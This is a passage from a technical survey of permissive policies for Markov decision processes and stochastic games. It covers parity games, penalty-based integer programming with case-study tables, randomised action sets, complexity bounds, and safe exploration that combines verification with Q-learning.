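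Bernet and colleagues prove a general version of this result for parity games, which can express requirements such as reaching a goal or visiting a place again and again. Two players move along a graph in which each position has a number. The first player wins an infinite play if the smallest number that appears infinitely often is even. The waiting example becomes a parity game if we number the waiting position 1 and the goal, where the play stays once it arrives, 2.

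In one of their games, a loop passes through a position numbered 1, and the player must not go round it forever. Blocking either of two moves in the loop prevents this, so there are two maximal memoryless sets of allowed moves, as in the crossings example. With memory, the player can keep both moves available until the run has passed through that position, say, 5 times. Any higher limit would also win and would allow more runs, so there is no largest rule.

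Bernet and colleagues show that a largest winning permissive policy exists only if the game is essentially a safety game, in which the player wins by staying in positions from which a win is still possible. To prove this, suppose that some endless path stays in those positions but loses, as waiting forever does in the waiting example. The player can follow the path for any finite number of steps and then switch to a winning policy. A largest winning permissive policy would have to allow all of these finite beginnings, so it would also allow the whole path, which loses.

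Wen and colleagues express the same boundary in terms of requirements. Citing *Reactive Safety* (Ehlers and Finkbeiner, 2011), they state that a maximally permissive policy exists precisely when the requirement is a reactive safety property. The player can satisfy such a requirement by avoiding certain states in a model that includes the interaction between the system and its environment. *Reactive Safety* shows that this class is strictly larger than the class of ordinary safety properties.

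For other requirements, Bernet and colleagues settle for a weaker goal. They call a winning policy permissive if it allows all the behaviour of every *memoryless* winning policy, and they prove that a permissive policy with finite memory always exists. If a memoryless policy returns to a position with an odd number without passing a smaller number on the way, it could repeat that loop forever and lose. A winning memoryless policy therefore visits each position with a given odd number at most once before a smaller number appears, so the number of such positions limits its total visits to them. Counting these visits and forbidding any above the limits turns the parity game into a safety game, which the procedure from the beginning of this section can solve.

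The waiting example has only one waiting position, so the limit is one visit and the rule allows only *go*. A higher limit would allow more waiting, but the counter would need more memory.

Wen and colleagues measured this trade-off on a 3-by-3 grid. A robot had to avoid another robot and keep returning to one of two corners. It earned a reward of 1 whenever the two robots were diagonal to each other, and later rewards counted for less, so the total could not exceed 10. They computed one permissive policy without a counter and several that limited the number of moves between visits to the corners. Within each one, the robot then learned the policy with the best worst-case reward.

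| Limit on the counter | Best reward learned | Learning time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| no counter | 5.74 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 8.09 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 8.87 | 16 |
| 10 | 9.46 | 42 |
| 20 | 9.86 | 276 |

The smallest counter gives most of the improvement and takes no extra learning time. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 adds only 0.4 to the reward but makes learning take more than six times as long.

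## Computing a permissive policy: penalties, integer programming and randomised sets

At the threshold of 0.1, neither of the two maximal safe sets for the crossings contains the other, so a designer needs another way to compare them. Dräger and colleagues assign a penalty to every action that a permissive policy disallows and search for the safe permissive policy with the lowest total penalty. They presented the framework in 2014 and published an extended version with full proofs in 2015.

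### Static and dynamic penalties

A penalty function ψ assigns a number ψ(s, a) ≥ 0 to each action a in each state s. This is the cost of disallowing a in s, so the designer gives high penalties to the actions that matter most. The local penalty of a state is the sum of ψ(s, a) over all the actions that the permissive policy disallows there. Two kinds of total are possible:

- The static penalty adds up the local penalties of all states.
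- The dynamic penalty is the expected sum of the local penalties along a run. A state counts each time the run visits it, so a restriction in a rarely visited state costs little. The expectation depends on which compliant policy the agent follows, and the dynamic penalty is the largest one.

The framework applies to stochastic games, which generalise MDPs. Some states belong to the agent and others to an opponent that represents the environment. Whoever owns the current state picks an action, and chance then determines the next state. A guarantee has to hold whatever the opponent does. Only the agent's actions carry penalties, because a designer can't restrict the environment.

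In the two-robot example, the first robot has to get from the north-west location to the south-east one in at most 5 moves on average. It can go south and then east, or east and then south, and the second robot can impede either eastward move. The worst-case averages of 3.5 and 5 moves follow from the transition probabilities in the 2015 version by Dräger and colleagues. If the second robot always interferes, the eastward move on the southern route succeeds with probability 0.4, so it takes 1/0.4 = 2.5 attempts on average. The move south brings the total to 3.5. On the northern route, the eastward move succeeds with probability 0.25 and takes 4 attempts on average, so the total is 5.

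Suppose every disallowed move incurs a static penalty of 1. The best permissive policy allows both routes and disallows only the move north from the south-west location, so its penalty is 1. If the robot may take up to 16 moves on average, the move north becomes acceptable too and the penalty falls to 0.

Suppose disallowing fast has a penalty of 1 at each crossing and disallowing slow has no penalty. Going slow everywhere then has a static penalty of 2, and each of the two maximal sets has a penalty of 1. Allowing every action would have a penalty of 0 but isn't safe.

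### The integer program

With many states, trying every permissive policy is impossible, so Dräger and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming. Each action gets a variable that is 1 if the permissive policy allows it and 0 if not. For the crossings, let F₁ and F₂ be these variables for going fast, and S₁ and S₂ those for going slow. Two further variables, x₁ and x₂, lie between 0 and 1 and bound the largest risk from each crossing. The program is to minimise

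(1 − F₁) + (1 − F₂)

subject to

- x₁ ≤ 0.1
- F₁ + S₁ ≥ 1 and F₂ + S₂ ≥ 1
- x₁ ≥ 0.1 + 0.9x₂ − (1 − F₁)
- x₁ ≥ x₂ − (1 − S₁)
- x₂ ≥ 0.1 − (1 − F₂)
- x₂ ≥ 0 − (1 − S₂)

The first constraint is the safety requirement, and the second line leaves the agent at least one action at each crossing. The other four constraints are the inequalities of the linear program for the largest risk, each with an added term that switches it on or off. If F₁ = 1, the term −(1 − F₁) vanishes and the inequality takes the risk of going fast into account. If F₁ = 0, the right-hand side is at most 0, so the inequality has no effect.

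Setting F₁ = F₂ = 1 forces x₂ ≥ 0.1 and x₁ ≥ 0.19, which violates the first constraint. With F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 0, the values x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0 satisfy every constraint, so the minimum is 1. Setting F₁ = 0 and F₂ = 1 gives a second solution with the same objective value.

The numbers x₁ and x₂ form a certificate function of the kind described in the previous section. They may be larger than the true risks but never smaller, so any solution of the program gives a safe permissive policy, even in a model with loops.

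Reaching a goal is harder, because x(s) then has to be a *lower* bound on what the agent achieves. Dräger and colleagues write the program for an expected reward of at least b. The probability of reaching a goal is the special case in which arrival earns 1. After scaling the rewards so that every expected total is below 1, they require:

1. x(s₀) ≥ b in the initial state s₀.
2. Σ y(s, a) ≥ 1 in each of the agent's states, where y(s, a) is the 0-or-1 variable for action a and the sum runs over all enabled actions.
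3. x(s) ≤ r(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, t) · x(t) + (1 − y(s, a)), where r(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s. The opponent's actions are always allowed, so in its states y(s, a) = 1.
4. x(s) ≤ α(s), where α(s) is 0 or 1.
5. y(s, a) = 1 − α(s) + Σ β(s, a, t), where β(s, a, t) is 0 or 1 for each possible next state t.
6. γ(t) < γ(s) + (1 − β(s, a, t)) + r(s, a), where γ gives each state a rank between 0 and 1.

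The first three constraints alone would accept a permissive policy that lets the agent wait forever. For *wait*, the third constraint reduces to x ≤ x, so the program could allow both *wait* and *go* and still give the result that the agent reaches the goal.

Constraints 4 to 6 rule this out. If x(s) is positive, then α(s) must be 1, and β must select exactly one possible next state for every allowed action. If the action earns no reward, the selected state must have a lower rank than the current one. For *wait*, β can select only the current state, which can't have a lower rank than itself. The program must therefore either disallow *wait* or set x(s) to 0.

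In general, an action without reward either can lead to a state with a higher x, or always keeps x the same and can lead to a state with a lower rank. In a finite model, these increases in x and drops in rank can't continue forever, so the run has some chance of earning a reward from every state with a positive value.

The objective is the total static penalty minus x(s₀). Dräger and colleagues scale every nonzero penalty to at least 1, so x(s₀) only breaks ties, in favour of the permissive policy with the better guarantee.

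Dynamic penalties need one more variable per state, for the expected penalty from that state onward, with inequalities like those for an expected cost. The minimum expected penalty can be infinite, for instance if the agent must keep returning to a state where some action is forbidden. Dräger and colleagues therefore first check that a safe policy exists. If one does but the integer program has no solution, every safe permissive policy has an infinite penalty.

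### Stopping the solver early

Integer programs can take exponentially long to solve, but solvers can find usable solutions before they finish. *On Verification and Controller*, a 2015 thesis by one of the framework's co-authors, shows this with a small knapsack problem. The solver must pack items with weights 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 and values 1, 2, 3 and 4 into a bag that holds a weight of 3. It starts with an empty bag and then finds a packing worth 6. At that point its upper bound on the best value is still 10, the total value of all four items. The solver proves this packing optimal only when it has lowered the bound to 6.

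Every intermediate answer in the computation of a permissive policy is safe, but it may disallow more actions than necessary. This suits systems that recompute their policies while they run. The thesis describes an app that fetches share prices from several online providers. A monitoring script queries each provider every second, averages the response times over five minutes and passes the averages to the model checker, which computes a new policy. Providers often stop responding for a couple of seconds. A policy that names only one provider then leaves the app stuck, whereas a permissive policy lets it switch to another without recomputing the policy.

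### The case studies

Dräger and colleagues built the method into PRISM-games, a version of PRISM for stochastic games, and tried it on six kinds of system. The last two columns of the table compare the time taken to find a single policy with the time taken to find the best permissive policy, using the commercial solver Gurobi.

| System | States | Requirement | Penalty | Single policy (s) | Permissive policy (s) |
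|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | 34,953 | deployed on preferred machines with probability ≥ 0.999 | 0.01 (dynamic) | 0.10 | 4.73 |
| Share-price app | 23,137 | expected response time ≤ 10,000 | 0.0013 (static) | 0.93 | 47.62 |
| Local power grid | 62,245 | a user deviates from the protocol with probability ≤ 0.1 | 52 (static) | 5.64 | 19.40 |
| Local power grid | 62,245 | the same, with probability ≤ 0.01 | 186 (static) | 0.04 | 12.27 |
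| Investor | 21,593 | expected profit ≥ 8.99 | 1 (static) | 2.20 | 208.95 |
| Team formation | 96,666 | task completed with probability ≥ 0.9999 | 0.890 (dynamic) | 0.83 | 3.84 |
| Sensor network | 1,240 | consensus with probability ≥ 0.9999 | 2 (static) | 0.05 | 1.65 |

Finding the permissive policy takes about 3 to 300 times as long as finding a single one. The number of states predicts this time poorly. The investor model takes about three and a half minutes, while team formation, with more than four times as many states, takes under 4 seconds. Dräger and colleagues point to the number of actions, since each action adds a 0-or-1 variable.

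The investor's penalty of 1 means that a single restriction, having to buy shares immediately, secures 90% of the best possible profit and leaves every later choice free. In the power grid, users should hold back at busy times, but a selfish user gains by ignoring this. Lowering the acceptable probability of deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the penalty from 52 to 186.

A second solver, CPLEX, needed about three minutes for team formation and did not finish the investor model within five. Numerical errors also made it sometimes return a permissive policy as optimal when it wasn't. A verifier can easily recheck the policy's safety in the smaller MDP, but it has no similarly easy way to check that no better policy exists.

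### Drawing the set of allowed actions at random

Dräger and colleagues also define a randomised permissive policy, which assigns each state a probability distribution over *sets* of actions. Each time the agent enters a state, the policy draws one of these sets at random, and the agent may take any action in it. The penalty for an action *a* in state *s* is ψ(s, a) times the probability that the drawn set leaves *a* out.

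Suppose that, at the robot's starting point, the draw gives {east, south} 50% of the time, only {south} 30% of the time and only {east} 20% of the time. The robot then goes south at least 30% of the time, when south is the only action allowed, and at most 80% of the time. A policy that picks each direction half of the time complies, but one that goes east 80% of the time doesn't.

For the requirement of 5 moves, this flexibility lowers the robot's penalty from 1 to 0.7. At the south-west location, the draw gives {east} with probability 0.7 and {north, east} with probability 0.3. (The published example has {north} in place of {east}. That must be a slip, because the robot could then always go north, which breaks the bound.)

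Suppose the draw at each crossing gives {fast, slow} with probability q and {slow} otherwise. The risk is largest when the agent goes fast whenever it may, and is then 1 − (1 − 0.1q)². This equals 0.1 at q = 10(1 − √0.9), or about 0.513. The penalty is then 2(1 − q), or about 0.974, slightly below the penalty of 1 for the best deterministic sets. Using different probabilities at the two crossings does not reduce the penalty further.

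The next table compares this with similar descriptions of what the agent does at each crossing.

| Rule at each crossing | Risk |
|---|---|
| The agent goes fast with probability 0.513 (stochastic policy) | 0.1 |
| The agent goes fast with a probability between 0.4 and 0.513 (interval policy) | 0.0784 to 0.1 |
| The agent may go fast with probability 0.513 (randomised permissive policy) | 0 to 0.1 |
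| The agent may always go fast (permissive policy) | 0 to 0.19 |

A stochastic policy fixes one distribution over actions, while a randomised permissive policy allows a set of distributions. Here, the agent can go fast with any probability from 0 to 0.513. Under an interval policy, the designer has to trust or verify that the agent's own probabilities stay within the bounds. A randomised permissive policy instead lets a component outside the agent draw the set of allowed actions at random and block the others, so the limit holds whatever probabilities the agent uses.

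That only works if the agent can't freely repeat the draw. If it may always wait at the crossing, it can wait until the draw allows going fast, and the largest risk is 0.19 again. The solver's Bellman equations account for this, but a designer who picks q by hand might overlook it.

The improvement from 1 to 0.974 also has drawbacks. The deterministic sets always leave the agent one fast crossing, so it can plan on having it, whereas the randomised sets may leave it two, one or none. As with a stochastic policy, the bound of 0.1 holds only before the draw. An agent that receives {fast, slow} at the first crossing can face a risk of up to about 0.146 from there on.

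### What randomised sets can achieve

The crossings show that randomised sets can be strictly better than deterministic ones. Dräger and colleagues prove this with a smaller example. An agent chooses once between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives none. Disallowing action 2 carries a penalty of 1. The expected reward must be at least 0.5 and the expected penalty at most 0.5. No deterministic set meets both limits, because the agent may earn nothing if action 2 is allowed, and the penalty is too high if it is disallowed. Drawing {action 1} and {action 2} with equal probability meets both limits exactly.

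There may be no best randomised permissive policy, however. In the waiting example, forbidding *wait* with any probability ε > 0 at each step is enough to guarantee the goal. If the penalty for disallowing *wait* is 1, the static penalty is ε, which can be as close to 0 as the designer likes but never 0. Under the dynamic penalty, choosing a smaller ε does not help. An agent that waits whenever it can stays for 1/ε steps on average and incurs a penalty of ε at each, so the expected total is 1 for every ε. Dräger and colleagues leave open whether a best randomised permissive policy always exists for dynamic penalties. If any deterministic permissive policy is safe, a best one exists, because there are only finitely many.

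A designer never needs more than two different sets in any state. To see why, plot each set in the draw as a point, with the reward it guarantees on the horizontal axis and its penalty on the vertical one. The result of the draw is a weighted average of these points, so it lies in the polygon that they span. Moving straight down to the edge of the polygon keeps the reward and lowers the penalty, and any point on an edge is an average of two corners. (The full proof also has to choose the two sets so that the agent can't keep returning to the state without earning anything.)

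For static penalties, one of the two sets can always contain the other, as {fast, slow} contains {slow} at the crossings. This isn't always possible for dynamic penalties, because allowing an extra action may lead the agent to states with more restrictions. Dräger and colleagues give an example in which the penalty is at least √2 (about 1.41) with nested sets but only 1 with sets that don't contain each other.

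### How hard the problem is

Finding a single safe policy in an MDP takes polynomial time, but finding the best permissive policy is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for many problems where none is known. The proof encodes the knapsack problem as an MDP in which the agent moves at random to a state representing one of the items. In each of these states, one action succeeds with a probability equal to the item's value (scaled to be at most 1), and the other waits. Disallowing *wait* incurs a penalty equal to the item's weight.

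If *wait* is allowed in a state, the agent may never leave, so the state contributes nothing to the guaranteed probability of success. The designer therefore has to choose the states in which to disallow *wait* and incur a penalty. Finding a permissive policy that reaches a given guarantee within a given penalty is then equivalent to the knapsack problem of choosing items that reach a given value within a given weight. Randomising doesn't help under dynamic penalties, because disallowing *wait* only some of the time still incurs the full penalty. For static penalties, Dräger and colleagues add further states so that disallowing *wait* only some of the time incurs a high penalty.

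For deterministic sets, deciding whether some safe permissive policy has a penalty of at most c is also *in* NP, because checking a proposed policy takes polynomial time. This remains true with an opponent, since checking a permissive policy in a game only requires solving an MDP.

For randomised sets, the program would have to multiply the unknown probability of drawing a set by the unknown value of what follows, so its constraints would no longer be linear. Dräger and colleagues instead express the problem as a formula about real numbers. This gives their best upper bound, PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The best probabilities can also be irrational, like the 10(1 − √0.9) at the crossings. Dräger and colleagues use this to show that the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is at most a given number. They describe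 finding a better bound than PSPACE for the square-root problem as a long-standing open problem.

A practical approximation restricts every probability to a multiple of 1/M, so that a deterministic permissive policy in a larger game can imitate the draw. For M = 10, chance first picks one of four new states with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the policy assigns one of the two sets to each state. Few extra states are needed because every multiple of 0.1 up to 1 is a sum of some of these four probabilities. In the crossings example, M = 10 does not improve on a penalty of 1, and M = 100 lowers it to 0.98.

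The larger game also takes longer to solve. With a limit of five minutes, a small version of the share-price model had a penalty of 19.13 with deterministic sets, 12.27 with M = 100 and 9.12 with M = 200. With M = 300, the penalty rose to 17.18 because the solver ran out of time before finding the optimum. Every multiple of 1/100 is also a multiple of 1/300, so the optimum with M = 300 can't be worse than with M = 100. For the investor, randomising didn't lower the penalty.

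### What a penalty leaves out

Dräger and colleagues say that penalties are for comparing permissive policies of the same system, and that a penalty's value need not mean anything on its own. Penalties have weaknesses even when used only for this comparison.

A static penalty depends on how the model is written. If a state is split in two, for example to record an irrelevant detail, the restrictions there count twice. The penalty for removing an action is also the same whether the agent has one action left or four. Suppose that two states have three actions each, all with equal penalties. Allowing two actions in both states incurs the same total penalty as allowing three in one and one in the other, but only the first choice lets the agent continue after losing any single action. If the policy is meant to tolerate such a loss, the designer can add a constraint to the integer program that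 keeps at least two actions in each important state.

The solver may arbitrarily drop an action whose penalty is zero. In the program for the crossings, allowing only fast at the first crossing scores the same as allowing both actions. To speed up the solver, Dräger and colleagues limit the permissive policy to at most one zero-penalty action per state.

The dynamic penalty can favour an even worse policy, because a run that ends early incurs fewer penalties. With the same penalties at the crossings, allowing both actions at the first crossing and only slow at the second has a dynamic penalty of 1. Allowing only fast at the first crossing reduces the penalty to 0.9, because the agent then crashes 10% of the time before reaching the second crossing. The optimal permissive policy therefore still meets the threshold but forces the agent to take the risky action, which nobody would want. A penalty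 above 0.1 for disallowing slow at the first crossing corrects this.

Finally, no penalty rewards a safety margin. Minimising restrictions tends to use up all the risk the threshold allows, as both maximal sets do at the crossings, so a small error in the model can make the permissive policy unsafe.

### Methods since 2015

Huynh and colleagues address the margin problem by requiring the guarantee to hold for every transition probability within given intervals. Their integer program maximises the number of allowed actions, which is equivalent to minimising a static penalty of 1 per disallowed action, and a designer can add weights. The program needs no ranking variables because they assume an earlier step has removed the loops in which a run could stay forever without reaching its target.

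Each inequality must now hold for infinitely many distributions. For any fixed values of x, the worst distribution lies at a corner of the region that the intervals define, so one inequality per corner is enough, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of possible next states. The second version of the program uses linear programming duality to replace the search for the worst distribution with a few extra variables per next state.

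The table gives the results for the largest model of each kind, computed on a laptop. The percentages are the share of actions that remain allowed, counting only states with a choice of actions.

| Task | States | Allowed by a single policy | Allowed by the permissive policy | Time with corners (s) | Time with duality (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 640 | 26% | 99% | 145 | 4.3 |
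| Vehicle navigation | 567 | 33% | 97% | 2,565 | 4,030 |
| Obstacle navigation | 113,036 | 24% | 74% | 3.2 | 14.8 |
| Warehouse navigation | 11,012 | 50% | 99.98% | 0.7 | 3.0 |

In the aircraft model, where actions have many possible next states, duality reduces the number of constraints from 2.8 million to about 60,000. In the other models, it only adds overhead. The smallest model takes by far the longest, over 40 minutes for 567 states, while obstacle navigation finishes in seconds because only a few dozen of its 113,036 states offer a choice of action. Scaling to "hundreds of thousands of states", as Huynh and colleagues put it, therefore depends on most of those states offering only one action.

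For obstacle navigation, the integer program was faster than PRISM's search for a single policy, which took 468 seconds. PRISM was slower because it used value iteration, which converges slowly on that model, so the result doesn't show that the permissive problem is easier.

Other recent work covers more general games. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) deals with games in which the players choose actions at the same time. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) starts from a given memoryless policy and searches heuristically for a permissive certificate function. The agent may then use any distribution over actions that doesn't raise the function's expected value, which is more flexible than a list of allowed actions. In a maintenance robot example, the certificate allows the risky path as long as the robot takes it with probability below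 0.5.

Similarly, a certificate with the values 0.1 and 0.05 at the crossings lets the agent go fast with a probability of up to about 0.526 at the first and 0.5 at the second, so it admits the half-and-half policy that every safe list of actions excludes. The values must still respect the threshold. A certificate equal to 1 in every state permits everything but, as *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* notes, gives no assurance of safety.

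## Permissive policies in safe exploration and planning

A designer sets the penalties in the previous section in advance, according to how much losing each action would matter. Often nobody knows this before the system runs. A robot, for example, finds out how much fuel a muddy path takes only by driving over it. Even so, a verifier can first compute a set of actions that is safe however the agent chooses among them, and a learning algorithm can then look for the most efficient policy that uses only those actions.

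### The argument and its premises

The argument for this division of labour has three premises:

1. The designer knows the transition probabilities of the MDP.
2. The designer doesn't know the costs or rewards, which the agent observes only when it acts.
3. Every policy that complies with the permissive policy keeps the risk within the threshold.

If the guarantee's assumptions hold, the agent can try any allowed action while it learns, and can keep whatever policy it ends up with, without exceeding the threshold in any run. This is true even if the agent changes its choices during a run, because the guarantee also covers history-dependent policies.

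The assumption most likely to fail is that the transition probabilities are known, because people often use reinforcement learning where they have no reliable model. If the designer knows only an interval for each probability, the method of Huynh and colleagues gives a permissive policy that is safe for all values in those intervals. If the designer knows less than that, the agent also has to learn the model. The agent in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts with a conservative policy that is known to be safe. It adds up the safety costs of each run and switches to the conservative policy when, by a pessimistic estimate, continuing could exceed its budget. It tries potentially unsafe behaviour only in simulation, using the model it has learned so far.

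If the designer knows the costs, the guarantee still holds, but there is no need to compute a permissive policy first. As Junges and colleagues point out, multi-objective model checking can in that case compute the lowest-cost safe policy directly.

The premise about compliant policies can fail when a designer certifies the options one at a time. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) apply the division of labour to a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. Each action is a complete controller with its own gains, which determine how strongly it reacts to errors in position and speed. They prove that each controller keeps the drone within a set of safe states, and a neural network then learns when to use each one. Any sequence of controllers would be safe if the same set worked for all of them, but the set in their proof depends on a matrix computed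 from the controller's gains, so it may differ between controllers. The proof therefore shows that each controller is safe when used alone, but not that switching between them is safe. In their simulations, every policy they evaluated stayed safe. The same problem arises at the two crossings if an agent mixes fast-slow and slow-fast.

Even when all three premises hold, the threshold applies to each run separately, and learning takes many runs. An agent with a crash risk of 0.1 per run has a probability of about 0.88 of crashing at least once in 20 runs. A positive threshold therefore suits exploration only if the designer can tolerate the expected number of failures. With a threshold of zero, the probability of a crash stays zero over any number of runs.

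### Exploring inside a safe set

Junges and colleagues turn the argument into an algorithm that repeats the two stages, each time with a different permissive policy. In their example, a robot must cross a room while a janitor moves about at random. The designer knows how both move but not how much fuel the robot uses on each kind of floor.

To find a safe permissive policy, they use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values of logical and numerical variables that satisfy a list of conditions. The conditions are the constraints of the integer program for the crossings, generalized to any MDP, with an "if" replacing the term that switches an inequality off. A true-or-false variable y(s, a) records whether the policy allows action a in state s, and a number p(s) is an upper bound on the risk from s. If y(s, a) is true, then p(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, t) · p(t), where the sum runs over all next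 states t.

The solver has no objective to optimize, so it may return a very restrictive solution, such as going slow at both crossings. Junges and colleagues therefore enlarge each solution to a locally maximal set before the agent explores it. They chose an SMT solver over integer programming because the algorithm adds a condition in every round, and an SMT solver can handle the new condition without starting again.

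A round has four steps.

1. The solver finds a safe permissive policy that satisfies all the conditions so far.
2. The agent explores inside it and learns the cheapest compliant policy. The cost of the cheapest safe policy found in any round is an upper bound on the best possible cost.
3. The program computes the lowest expected cost of *any* policy in the original MDP, safe or not. It uses the true cost of every action that the agent has tried and a known minimum for the others. No safe policy can be cheaper, so this is a lower bound.
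4. If the two bounds are equal, the best safe policy has been found and the algorithm stops. It also stops if the cost is already low enough for the designer. Otherwise, it blocks the policy σ that the agent has just learned, by adding the condition that y(s, σ(s)) is false in at least one state s.

The second step uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future cost of taking action a in state s. When the agent takes a, incurs a cost c and arrives in t, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) a little towards c + min Q(t, b), where the minimum is only over the actions b that the permissive policy allows in t. The initial estimates are deliberately too low, so that the agent tries actions it has not taken before.

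Suppose that going fast takes 1 minute at either crossing, while going slow takes 2 minutes at the first and 5 at the second. At the start, the agent knows only that each crossing takes at least 1 minute, and it wants to minimise the expected time until the run ends.

In the first round, the solver might allow both actions at the first crossing and only slow at the second. The agent learns that fast-slow is the best of the allowed policies, with an expected time of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 minutes. The lower bound comes from the unsafe policy fast-fast, which takes 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 minutes. The new condition prevents later permissive policies from allowing both fast at the first crossing and slow at the second.

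In the second round, the solver allows only slow at the first crossing and both actions at the second. The agent finds slow-fast, which takes 3 minutes. The lower bound is still 1.9, so the algorithm blocks slow-fast too. Only slow-slow remains, and the agent doesn't need to try it because it can work out from what it has already learned that slow-slow takes 7 minutes. After that, no safe permissive policy satisfies all the conditions, which proves that slow-fast is best.

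The algorithm eventually finds the best safe policy among the memoryless deterministic ones, because it considers all of them. A randomised policy may have an even lower cost. Junges and colleagues suggest giving each state a limited number of distributions over actions to choose from, which would also cover some stochastic policies.

Blocking may make the agent perform worse while it explores, because every later permissive policy excludes the best policy found so far. Keeping that policy available would improve performance but could severely restrict what the agent explores.

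### How well the bounds close

Junges and colleagues tested three kinds of task. In the janitor task, a robot has to reach the opposite corner of a 5-by-5 grid using as little fuel as possible. In the line task, a machine such as a sawmill follows a straight line and deviates more often at higher speeds. In the explorer task, a vehicle crosses a grid and has to contact its controller regularly over unreliable channels, which uses a lot of energy. The table shows the state of each test after the last reported round. The times cover only the computation of the permissive policies. They have no stated unit but are probably in seconds.

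| Task | States | Threshold | Rounds | Time | Lower bound | Cheapest safe policy found | True optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor | 625 | 0.1 | 2 | 2,578 | 84 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| Line, smaller | 455 | 0.01 | 13 | 306 | 715.9 | 716.5 | 716.0 |
| Line, larger | 625 | 0.12 | 8 | 738 | 965.6 | 966.7 | 966.0 |
| Explorer, smaller | 823 | 0.08 | 3 | 105 | 0.3 | 57.3 | 54.5 |
| Explorer, larger | 1,495 | 0.12 | 7 | 1,319 | 0.42 | 78.2 | 72.9 |

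A single round often gets close to the optimum. The first round reaches it in the janitor task and comes within 0.2% of it in the smaller line task. The explorer task needs more rounds. In its smaller version, the cost falls from 113.3 to 74.9 and then to 57.3, which is still 5% above the optimum.

But the two bounds don't meet in any of these tests, so the algorithm never confirms an optimum by comparing them. In the janitor task, the second round takes more than twice as long as the first and changes neither bound. In the explorer task, the lower bound is almost useless because it covers unsafe policies as well as safe ones, and a vehicle that unsafely never contacts its controller uses hardly any energy. Junges and colleagues suggest computing the bound with multi-objective model checking, which could exclude unsafe policies.

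They also found that a permissive policy with many allowed actions can leave the agent little to explore, because the solver can make part of the MDP unreachable and then allow every action there without risk. They conclude that a measure of permissiveness should count only states that the agent can reach, but steering the solver towards policies that are permissive in those states slowed it down drastically.

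### When the set excludes the best policy

The crossings show how much time an agent can lose by relying on a single safe set. An agent that stops after the first round has a policy that takes 5.5 minutes instead of 3. If going slow at the second crossing took 50 minutes, the best policy in the first set would take 46 minutes, while slow-fast would still take 3. The loss grows without limit as going slow at the second crossing takes longer.

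Wen and colleagues identify when such a loss can't happen. They study games between a system and an opponent, with a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always avoid a collision" and "visit this corner again and again". Their method computes one permissive policy, removes from the game every move the policy forbids, and then learns in the game that remains. Verification requires knowing which moves are possible, but not how likely the opponent is to make them.

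The learning algorithm is a variant of Q-learning that picks the action with the highest reward, assuming the opponent always replies in the most damaging way. If the permissive policy is maximally permissive, every winning policy remains available, so the learned policy approaches the best possible one. Wen and colleagues state this as a theorem for requirements that restrict only the starting position and each single step. For such requirements, computing the permissive policy takes time proportional to the number of moves in the game.

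They checked the theorem on a 4-by-4 grid, with the collision rule and the reward for diagonal positions from their counter experiment, but no corners to visit. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a robot that needs k steps to reach a diagonal position can earn at most 10 × 0.9ᵏ. After about 320,000 learning steps in 16 seconds, the learned values were 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, exactly the maximum values for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3. On a 10-by-10 grid, learning took about 15.6 million steps and 13 minutes.

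Wen and colleagues then added a requirement for which no maximally permissive policy exists. The robot also had to keep visiting two opposite corners, as long as the other robot kept visiting the remaining two. The robot never took a forbidden move, but the learned values were lower than before because its permissive policy had excluded the better ways of winning. The requirement itself should hardly affect the best reward, since the robot can follow the earlier policy for as many moves as it likes before heading for a corner.

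In the counter experiment, allowing more moves between visits to the corners recovered most of the reward, so memory is one way to reduce the loss. Junges and colleagues reduce it by trying several sets. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a safety level to each state. When the agent acts, it also chooses the safety levels of the possible next states, within limits that keep the total risk below the threshold. Every memoryless policy in this larger model is safe, and the best of them is close to the best safe policy in the original model.

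An agent that learns its model can miss the optimal policy for another reason. At first it can certify only a few policies as safe, and if it uses only those, it may never gather the data needed to certify a better one. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the agent therefore deliberately enlarges its safe set. Enlarging the set doesn't help at the crossings, where the agent knows the risks exactly and the two sets still can't be merged.

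### Replacing an action at run time

The agent can also use the set after learning has finished. Dräger and colleagues designed their framework for systems whose available actions or constraints change while they run. If an action becomes unavailable, the system can take another allowed one without being verified again, because removing actions from a safe permissive policy leaves it safe.

The replacement works only if at least one allowed action remains. In the crossings example, one permissive policy allows both actions at the first crossing and only slow at the second. If the agent can't go slow at the first crossing, it goes fast, and the risk is still at most 0.1. If it can't go slow at the second, no allowed action remains there. An agent that hasn't set out yet can recompute its policy and choose slow-fast. But if it has already crossed fast, it can only continue by crossing fast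 again, which gives the whole plan a risk of 0.19 that recomputing can't lower.

The guarantee also holds under a new constraint that only forbids actions, on the same condition. A preference, such as saving energy after dark, doesn't forbid any actions, so a planner can search the smaller MDP for the policy that best satisfies it. But a stricter safety requirement needs a new check. If the threshold drops from 0.1 to 0.05, the permissive policy for the crossings is no longer safe, and the agent has to go slow at both.

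### Faults in policies that are already trained

Many neural policies are trained with rewards for reaching a goal and penalties for failure, but with no permissive policy to restrict them. Engineers must find out after training where such a policy becomes unsafe. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*. In their models, each action has a set of possible outcomes without probabilities. Safety is absolute, meaning that a policy is safe from a state if none of its possible runs from there reaches a failure state. A state is safe if some policy is safe from it.

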